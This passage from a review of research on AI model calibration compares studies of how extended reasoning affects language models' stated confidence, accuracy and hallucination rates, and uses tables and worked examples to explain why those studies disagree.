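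For GPT, however, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally on correct patches (by 11 points) and faulty ones (by 12), and AUROC did not improve. Rescaling GPT's ordinary ratings to fit the outcomes reduced ECE to 1 point, but a constant forecast of 35% would have done the same. The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish correct patches from faulty ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on faulty ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. With so few successes, neither difference is statistically significant.

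### Ratings before and after solving a problem

Question-answering gives a simpler comparison, because the same model can rate its chance of success, solve the problem and then rate its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) reported such ratings for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. In the first prompt, Kale told the model not to attempt the problem.

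| Model and problems | ECE in points, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 19.5 → 19.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38.1 → 31.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 48.3 → 28.6 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7.1 → 7.7 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 18.8 → 10.8 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 34.1 → 47.2 | 0.77 → 0.70 |

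Models often judged their chance of being right more accurately after working through the problem. The clearest case was Claude on mathematics. Its forecasts were no better than guessing, but its later ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well. Trivia ratings changed little, perhaps because recalling a fact produces less new evidence than working through a problem.

Claude's confidence ratings got worse as it worked on logic puzzles. ECE rose from 34.1 to 47.2 points, which is more than the margin of error, but the fall in AUROC is less certain. Both ratings were for the same answers, so accuracy was the same. If Claude was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen by about 13 points.

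Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty. Another possible explanation is the test's limit of 450 tokens per response. If Claude ran out of tokens on a puzzle, it may have rated a sound but unfinished solution highly, even though it never reached the right answer. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help tell these explanations apart.

Models' confidence in wrong answers generally fell after they answered, but often not by enough. In a sample of 200 errors, average confidence in answers containing made-up facts fell only from 84% to 76%. The size of the change didn't distinguish made-up facts from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge.

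### Becoming decisive without becoming accurate

A model can become surer of its forecast without the forecast becoming more accurate. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, published an experiment in November that measured the first of these changes. They had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to problems from the MATH collection. They then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" The score was

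J = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model gave to each reply.

As more of the solution became available, J moved towards 1 on problems where the model's final reply was yes and towards 0 where it was no. Its AUROC for predicting that reply also rose. But the final reply is the model's own judgement and may be wrong. J at the end of the solution determines the reply, so J shortly before the end will nearly always predict it. Both trends would appear even if the replies were no more accurate than chance.

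Testing whether forecasts become more accurate as a model reasons requires comparing each forecast with whether the model solved the problem. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* did this for Qwen3-8B using a probe. Between 4 and 32 reasoning tokens, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 on hard ones. The overall AUROC declined later, mainly because the model had finished the easy problems and only hard ones remained. The model could write only 512 tokens, so some of the failures were probably unfinished solutions, and the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be long.

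Over longer runs, a model's confidence can keep growing after its accuracy levels off. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut recorded solutions to the 2025 AIME every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer at each cut. They defined certainty as the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer. Average certainty kept rising towards 100% after the number of correct answers had levelled off.

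High certainty did not reliably mean a right answer. The reported scores imply that, within 31,000 tokens, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 99% certainty on about 29 of the 30 problems and got slightly fewer than half of those right. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the same certainty on about 25 problems and got 84% of them right.

When a wrong answer lost a point and declining to answer scored zero, the DeepSeek model's average score peaked at 6.9 with 11,000 tokens and fell to −0.8 with 31,000. The answers that first reached 99% certainty after 11,000 tokens therefore included about eight more wrong answers than right ones per test.

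### Deciding whether to continue

In September 2026, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, defined the accuracy gain from continuing after t tokens as

Uₜ = 1[the final answer is right] − 1[the current answer is right],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The gain is 1 if further thinking corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. As with tools, a model that is probably right already has little to gain, and one that is probably wrong may not benefit either.

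Hosseini and colleagues measured the gain from continuing to reason in 480 attempts at 2024 AIME problems by a Nemotron model with 8 billion parameters. Just before each "Wait" in its reasoning, they had the model give a trial answer and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of that answer's tokens. The average gain was largest when confidence was low and close to zero when it was high. But after first reaching 95% confidence, the model still wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens.

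DEER, an existing method, stops the model as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues instead trained models to state their confidence partway through their reasoning. They used the probability each model gave its own trial answer as the training target, so they needed no answer key. The training did not reward shorter reasoning, and afterwards the models answered questions as usual, without reporting confidence or following a stopping rule. The table shows average accuracy and the change in tokens across five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems.

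| Model | Original accuracy | After confidence training | With DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2%, 11% fewer tokens | 48.7%, 50% fewer |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1%, 10% fewer | 53.1%, 21% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5%, 19% fewer | 49.8%, 55% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8%, 11% fewer | 69.9%, 3% fewer |

Confidence training saved tokens in every model without a statistically significant change in accuracy. DEER usually saved more tokens but often stopped too early, especially on programming problems. With DEER, Nemotron's accuracy on one programming test fell from 44.2% to 17.4%.

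The savings depended on the confidence labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels between examples, token use stayed the same for Gemma and rose by 4% for Nemotron. Labels showing whether each trial answer was right reduced token use by 3% for Nemotron but raised it by 6% for Gemma. So the shorter reasoning probably doesn't come from a better estimate of the chance of success. The confidence labels were more closely related to whether the trial answer matched the final one than to whether it was right, so the models may have learned to recognise when an answer had stopped changing.

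A settled answer can also be a signal to stop thinking. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model's current answer would match the one it would give after using its full thinking budget. They used separate problems to choose a stopping threshold that would keep the error rate below a set limit. In one example, the model reached the right answer at step 38, and the probe estimated a 72% chance that this answer was final. The estimate fell to 48% while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 98.5% when it reached the same answer again.

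On problems like those used in training, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with no measured loss of accuracy. That test had only 50 problems, so it could have missed a loss of several percentage points. On three other sets of mathematics and science problems, the method saved at most 20%, and on one of them it did no better than a fixed token limit. The guarantee on the error rate applies only to tasks similar to those used to set the threshold.

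A second probe, trained to predict whether the current answer was correct, was overconfident and worked less well on new kinds of problems. A model may also never reach the right answer, so a rule that stops it only at a correct answer may never stop it. The probe for settled answers can stop these runs too, and it tended to cut more thinking from problems that the model failed even at the full budget. But the user can't tell from the stop signal whether the model has solved the problem or settled on a wrong answer.

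## Whether confidence tracks accuracy as thinking time varies

A model's stated confidence may be more or less reliable after 10,000 tokens of thinking than after 500, which matters to a user deciding how far to trust an answer. Longer thinking can change both the answer and the confidence, so *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap separately for each thinking budget. The gap shrinks if a larger budget raises accuracy more than confidence, and grows if it raises confidence more.

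Studies from 2025 and 2026 have reached different conclusions about whether more thinking makes a model's confidence more accurate. One reason to expect it to help is that, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model that has finished thinking can judge a particular answer instead of the question in general.

### Thinking compared with little or no thinking

Most of the evidence for improvement comes from comparing models that reason at length with models that hardly do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters against non-reasoning versions of the same base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, then rated how likely each answer was to be correct by choosing one of ten labels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). All the models received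 the same instruction to reason step by step.

The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Reasoning adds little accuracy on such questions, so any change in calibration is easier to interpret. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model's result first.

| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
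| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 8.4 → 2.9 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 13.0 → 10.4 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 24.6 → 20.9 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 30.2 → 28.8 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

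Calibration error fell in every row, although accuracy fell in four of the six, so better answers can't explain the improvement. The reasoning models reported lower confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in one of two confidence labels, which stand for about 85% and 95%, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. R1-Distill-Qwen still rarely reported confidence below 55%, which helps explain why its calibration error remained large on NonambigQA, where it got half the questions wrong.

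Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is slightly too high. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on all six question sets, which suggests a copying error. R1-Distill-Qwen also had a higher calibration error than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (10.5 points against 9.4), and the count doesn't seem to reflect this.

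The comparison also depends on how the models state their confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number instead of a label, the reasoning models had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons but a lower calibration error in only five. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a calibration error of 30.6 points, against 21.7 for GLM-4. The reasoning models' advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore more robust than their advantage in stating accurate probabilities.

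Separate reasoning and non-reasoning models differ in training as well as in how long they think. Qwen3 allows a comparison within the same model because its thinking can be turned on or off. In a version of the test that used verbal labels without numbers, turning thinking on lowered its calibration error on TriviaQA from 16.9 to 7.9 points and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. Accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%.

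*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it compared five reasoning models with six chat models. The study was preregistered, so its analysis was planned in advance. One test gave the model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at death, then to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. The average calibration error was 3.7 points for the reasoning models and 15.0 for the chat models, although both groups guessed the age at death about equally well.

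The chat models in that study include small and old ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 3, so the averages overstate what reasoning alone contributes. DeepSeek's two models make a fairer comparison. The chat model V3 had an average confidence of 63.7% against a true chance of success of 53.3%, while the reasoning model R1 had 57.2% against 54.4%.

### The first few hundred tokens

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used budget forcing to vary how long a single model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, spent thinking. They asked it 270 questions from five sets covering facts and mathematics, and it gave its confidence as a percentage after each answer.

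With no thinking, the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 thinking tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% on right answers but fell to about 80% on wrong ones.

| Questions | Thinking | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
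| Mathematics | none | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | about 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

On factual questions, the model became much better at spotting its errors but still made almost as many. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA results.

Podolak and Verma describe the improvement as better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, and the model remained very overconfident. With 100 to 500 tokens of thinking, its average confidence works out at about 89%, 26 points above its accuracy. Without thinking, the gap must have been at least 45 points, since confidence was about 95% on right answers and above 80% on wrong ones. The gap narrowed mainly because accuracy rose by 22 points, rather than because confidence fell.

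With longer thinking, the AUROC rose only a little further, from 0.80 to 0.85 by 3,400 tokens. This increase could be chance, because with 270 questions each value is uncertain by about 0.05 either way.

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and can only infer it from the alternatives it has written down. They gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning without the stated confidence and had it predict the final answer. The spread of its predictions identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85). The written reasoning therefore contains enough information to judge the answer, but that information may already have been available before the reasoning was written. Probes like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues can partly predict success before the first token of a response.

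### Natural length and forced length

Yoon and colleagues measured how confidence changes during a chain of thought by cutting each chain off at every tenth of its length and having the model answer and rate its confidence in the answer. They used factual questions, where stopping early does little harm to accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination improved steadily as the reasoning went on, except for Qwen3's calibration error, which showed no reliable trend. The non-reasoning models, whose chains of thought were short, did not improve consistently, and on NonambigQA their confidence ratings were best before any reasoning.

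When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to finished reasoning on NonambigQA to make the reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point, the confidence ratings did not reliably improve. Longer thinking therefore went with better confidence ratings up to that point, but not clearly beyond it.

They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which parts mattered. GPT-4.1 removed certain passages, and R1-Distill-Qwen then answered and rated its confidence using only the edited reasoning. The table gives results on TriviaQA.

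| Reasoning in view | Accuracy | ECE in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 4.2 | 0.78 |
| Without the part assessing confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 0.84 |
| Only steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 16.1 | 0.73 |
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 | 0.69 |

When the model saw only the reasoning that supported its answer, it was as badly calibrated as when it had not reasoned at all. Seeing rejected alternatives and changes of direction apparently limited its overconfidence, while explicit reflection on confidence had little effect. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers by confidence, because it mostly gave 95% to right answers and 65% to wrong ones.

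The edited text is an artificial case, since anyone who reads only the arguments for an answer will tend to believe it. Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence that the style of reasoning matters. They had three non-reasoning models imitate three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slower, more doubtful reasoning. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

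### Answering only when confident

Better discrimination is valuable if a model can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining scores zero. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer costs one point, the threshold is 50%. If it costs 20, the threshold is about 95%.

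In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) used scoring rules like these to study thinking time. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, rather than having the model state it, and accepted only answers with confidence above a threshold of 0, 50% or 95%.

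With the threshold at 95%, the models answered few problems at small budgets but got most of those right. As the budget grew, they answered more, and the share of these answers that were right sometimes fell. The score can still rise when this happens. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that answers five problems and gets all five right scores 5, while one that answers 20 and gets 15 right scores 10. DeepSeek-R1 also found more right answers as the budget grew, and its average confidence in them rose.

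The usefulness of a model's confidence could not be judged from its accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1 and s1 answered every question, their accuracy improved at similar rates with more thinking time. When they answered only above 95% confidence and lost a point for each error, DeepSeek-R1 did much better than s1 at longer thinking times.

The test has only 30 problems, and its budgets end at 8,000 tokens. In the similar test by Nogueira and colleagues, the score with a one-point penalty fell after 11,000 tokens, so the gains that Jurayj and colleagues found may apply only while extra thinking still produces many new right answers.

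### Confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident as they think longer, but its results are more mixed than that. The researchers tested o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet token budgets meant to match those levels. The models answered five sets of questions, ranging from school science to obscure facts, and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

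Averaged over all the questions and both models, higher effort improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy. Little changed on StrategyQA, where the models already did well. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by considerably more.

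Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so calibration error equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could become more confident in its persistent errors as it thinks longer. Suppose a model gives all its answers, right or wrong, the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 60% at low effort to 67% at high effort, it is well calibrated both times, yet its confidence on the questions it always misses rises by 7 percentage points. Higher confidence in persistent errors does show that the extra thinking failed to expose them, which is bad for a user who receives one. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of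 growing overconfidence because it includes the right answers as well.

The SimpleQA result also seems to conflict with the other studies, in which thinking improved confidence estimates most clearly on factual questions. Podolak and Verma took some of their questions from SimpleQA. But they started from no thinking, as did Yoon and colleagues, while Mei and colleagues started from low effort.

A model can also use extra compute to criticise an answer after giving it. Mei and colleagues passed the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws before rating the answer. This lowered calibration error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. A neutral request to reconsider the confidence did not help on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after the search for flaws, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Kaddour and colleagues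 found that asking a reviewer to look for bugs made the later Claude Opus 4.5 less overconfident, so the increase is probably not a lasting trait of Claude models.

### Guessing how certain scientists are

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make the most direct claim that thinking causes overconfidence. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid these labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. A second test used agents that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

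Overconfidence here is how far the model's average label exceeded the scientists' average, with labels scored from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). On the climate statements, the model's average was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

The experiment shows that a few hundred tokens of thinking made Gemini exaggerate how well established findings in climate science and cancer research are, which could mislead the public. But the percentages are not overconfidence gaps in the usual sense, because Gemini never estimated how likely its own guesses were to be right. It could label a statement "very high confidence" while giving only a 50% chance that the scientists had chosen that label.

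The results also don't show a steady decline in accuracy with longer thinking. The model guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without thinking, 45.0% at its best budget below 200 tokens, 35.7% with 768 tokens, and 41.7% again with the maximum, 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the effect of thinking length. The quoted increases in overconfidence all occur within the first 400 tokens. The model is from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from late 2026.

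### Ranges for unknown numbers

Two studies from April 2026 asked newer models for ranges. If a model gives a 90% range for each of many quantities, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage. The model's stated confidence is the same at every effort level, so it is overconfident whenever coverage is lower than that stated confidence.

For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) wrote 1,000 questions from news articles, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. All 11 models in their main test fell short of 90% coverage, with the best at 79.1%. They varied the effort setting for four models, which received some background information but could not search. The table gives coverage and a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, where lower is better.

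| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 7.43 | 78.4%, 6.97 | 76.0%, 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 7.45 | 69.7%, 7.05 | 72.6%, 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 8.35 | 71.4%, 8.12 | 72.7%, 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, 8.62 | not available | 65.0%, 8.29 |

The second number penalizes wide ranges, because giving enormous ranges is an easy way to improve coverage. For a range from l to u, the score is log u − log l, plus 20 times the distance on the log scale by which the true value falls outside the range. A range from 100 to 200 has a score of 0.69. If the true value is 220, the miss adds 1.91.

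Higher effort clearly helped Opus 4.5. Its coverage rose by 7 points and its score improved, so it wasn't just widening its ranges. The changes for the other models were small. With about 1,000 questions, the difference between two coverage figures has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the gains for Sonnet and Gemini and the loss for GPT-5.1 could all be chance. Sonnet's and Gemini's scores improved at each step, which is some further evidence that effort helped them. GPT-5.1 had the best coverage of the four at low effort and showed no lasting gain from more thinking.

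When Qin and Andriushchenko let models search for news articles, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. They attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, since a model keeps searching when the answer is hard to find.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no overall benefit from more reasoning effort. They asked nine reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and give a 95% range for each. They ran most of the models at low, medium and high effort.

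The ranges were far too narrow at every effort level. Only 9% to 44% contained the true value, depending on the model and the effort. When the models' results were pooled, effort made no significant difference to the share of ranges containing the true value (p = 0.25) or to how well the stated estimates fit the true values (p = 0.22). With about 2,700 to 3,200 usable answers per level, a change of more than about 3 percentage points would probably have been detected. The models gave wider ranges at higher effort, but not by enough, or not on the right questions, to contain noticeably more true values.

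Missing answers complicate this result. At low effort, DeepSeek's model had a budget of 2,000 tokens and usually ran out before answering, so it gave a usable response to only 11% of the questions. These were apparently easy, because its median error was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered every question. Gemini 3 Pro also skipped 21.5% of the questions at low effort and none at high, and its median error rose from 15.9% to 20.9%. More thinking probably didn't make either model worse. A fairer test would compare effort levels using only the questions that a model answered at every level.

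GPT-5.2's median error, by contrast, fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, with slightly fewer missing answers. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 23% throughout, although it gained the most from effort on *QuantSightBench*. The forecasting questions in that benchmark came with background material to reason about, while a model that doesn't remember the data behind an obscure health statistic has little to reason about.

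Hobor and colleagues got a much larger improvement without extra thinking. They used 30% of a model's answers to estimate how much its ranges needed widening, then widened the ranges in the remaining answers accordingly. Coverage rose close to the intended 95% in most cases. This method needs similar questions with known answers, which a user often won't have.

### Models in late 2026

There is less public data on the newest models, and it shows whether a model declines to answer rather than how confident it says it is. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Declining doesn't change the score, so a calibrated model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which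 is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

Raising effort from one high setting to the next makes very little difference. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right at max effort and 67% at xhigh. In an earlier ranking, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. Artificial Analysis listed both accuracy and net score for Claude Opus 5 at two settings, so we can also calculate how many of its answers were wrong. The table compares the Opus 5 results with those of two newer models. The figures are accurate to about a point. The Opus 5 rows come from an older ranking, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

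| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Opus 5's hallucination rate was about 60% at both settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%, and Fable 5.1's works out at nearly 70%. Hallucination rates therefore differ far more between models than between the top effort settings. These comparisons leave out low and medium effort, where studies of older models found most of the change.

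A model can have a high hallucination rate without being badly calibrated. About three quarters of Fable 5.1's attempted answers are right, so answering gains it points on average. It also answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, which leaves it with fewer and presumably harder questions to get wrong. But Gemini has the higher net score, 54 to 46, because it declines many of the questions it would have missed.

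No one appears to have published both stated confidence and accuracy at every effort setting for a model released in late 2026. The closest recent evidence is Kale's October study of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used only one token limit.

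## Why studies of longer reasoning disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether longer thinking makes models overconfident comes from comparing different things. A common argument that it does is that models become more confident in their wrong answers as they think longer. This argument assumes that confidence in wrong answers does rise, that the rise means worse calibration, and that the thinking causes it.

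### Confidence in wrong answers

Longer reasoning raises models' confidence in their wrong answers in some tests but not in others. Mei and colleagues found this rise on questions that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed at every effort level. In Podolak and Verma's test, however, a few hundred tokens of thinking lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's confidence in its wrong answers.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can become more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. At a low budget, it gives every answer a 50% chance of being right. At a high budget, it finds good evidence for half of its answers and gives those a 90% chance.

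| Budget | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| High | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| High | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The stated confidence matches the accuracy in every row, but average confidence in wrong answers still rises from 50% to (5 × 90% + 25 × 50%) / 30, or about 57%. When a model correctly assigns 90% confidence to some answers, one in ten of those answers will be wrong, and those errors raise the average.

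Looking only at questions missed at every budget can make the rise in confidence larger, because it selects misleading questions. Suppose the model starts with the same 100 answers, each at 50% confidence, and then checks them. It finds and corrects 30 of the 50 wrong answers and never flags a right one. Of the 70 answers that pass the check, 50 are right, so a calibrated model should now give each of them 71% confidence. The other 20 are wrong both times, yet the model's confidence in them has risen by 21 percentage points. An experimenter with the answer key can pick out these 20, but to the model they look the same as the 50 right answers.

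A fairer test is whether answers with the same stated confidence are right less often after more thinking. Mei and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they pooled their question sets, higher effort increased the share of answers rated between 90% and 95%, but those answers were less accurate. Calibration therefore worsened in that range, although average calibration error across the question sets fell.

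Another test would keep the answer fixed. The model would rate an answer after a little thinking, then rate the same answer again after much more. A calibrated model's average confidence in the wrong answers can't rise in this case. For example, if it raises its confidence in half of the 100 original answers from 50% to 80% and lowers it to 20% for the other half, its average confidence in the wrong ones falls to 32%. A rise would show that at least one set of ratings was miscalibrated.

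### Comparisons that get mixed

Studies that seem to test the same claim often make different comparisons. Whether longer thinking explains a change in calibration depends on what else differs between the short and long conditions.

Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models measures the effect of training as well as thinking time. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think makes them correct themselves, test hypotheses and acknowledge uncertainty more often. Acknowledging uncertainty was often unrelated or negatively related to being right. A reasoning model may therefore be better calibrated because of how it learned to reason, and a non-reasoning model wouldn't necessarily become as well calibrated by writing more.

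The same training can also help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (*Thinking Out Loud*, 2025) report that the training improved small models' stated confidence on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, but that the trained models said "I don't know" much less often on factual questions.

Results can also depend on whether a model stops reasoning on its own or is forced to continue. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, confidence ratings improved up to a model's natural stopping point but not reliably beyond it. A study that covers only the reasoning before that point would show that thinking helps, while one that covers only the reasoning after it might show no benefit.

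Comparing a model's long and short reasoning mostly means comparing its reasoning on hard and easy problems. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 school maths problems and reports that calibration worsens with each step. Expected calibration error rose from 18.6 points at the first step to 31.2 at the eighth.

But only long solutions have an eighth step. Zhao's confidence score, calculated from token probabilities, hardly varied and could not exceed 82%. The reported errors imply that about 62% of all solutions were right, but only about 50% of those with eight steps. The higher calibration error therefore probably comes from harder problems rather than from rising confidence.

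Extra thinking gives a model more ways to check an answer it derived than one it recalled. For example, it can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in. It can't do this for an obscure date it doesn't remember, though listing other possible dates may make it less sure. This may be why Mei and colleagues found that higher effort improved calibration on graduate-level science but worsened it on obscure facts.

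The climate test by Lacombe and colleagues is closer to recall, and it measures agreement with the confidence labels experts gave to statements, rather than correctness. Web search helped much more than thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 88.3% of the labels with search, compared with 45.0% at its best thinking budget. The climate reports print the labels next to the statements, so the model may have found them by searching. The result therefore doesn't show that search makes a model better at judging evidence.

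### How early commitment could cause overconfidence

Thinking could also plausibly cause real overconfidence. A model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier reasoning. If it leans towards an answer early on, it may write a long argument for that answer. When it later rates its confidence, it may treat that argument as independent evidence.

Showing a model the reasoning behind an answer can make it more likely to accept that answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. They then asked several models to judge whether each answer was correct, with and without showing them Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The table gives the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published results.

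| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The answers were the same in both conditions, so the reasoning must have caused the difference. Qwen3-8B's result is the most relevant because it was judging its own reasoning. That reasoning made it accept far more of its wrong answers. The stronger judges generally became more sceptical, and Claude rejected nearly half of the right answers. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made every judge more likely to accept its wrong answers.

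Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. False statements had a stronger effect. The judges therefore responded to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to whether it was true. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on finished reasoning, so the results don't show how a model's confidence changes while it is thinking.

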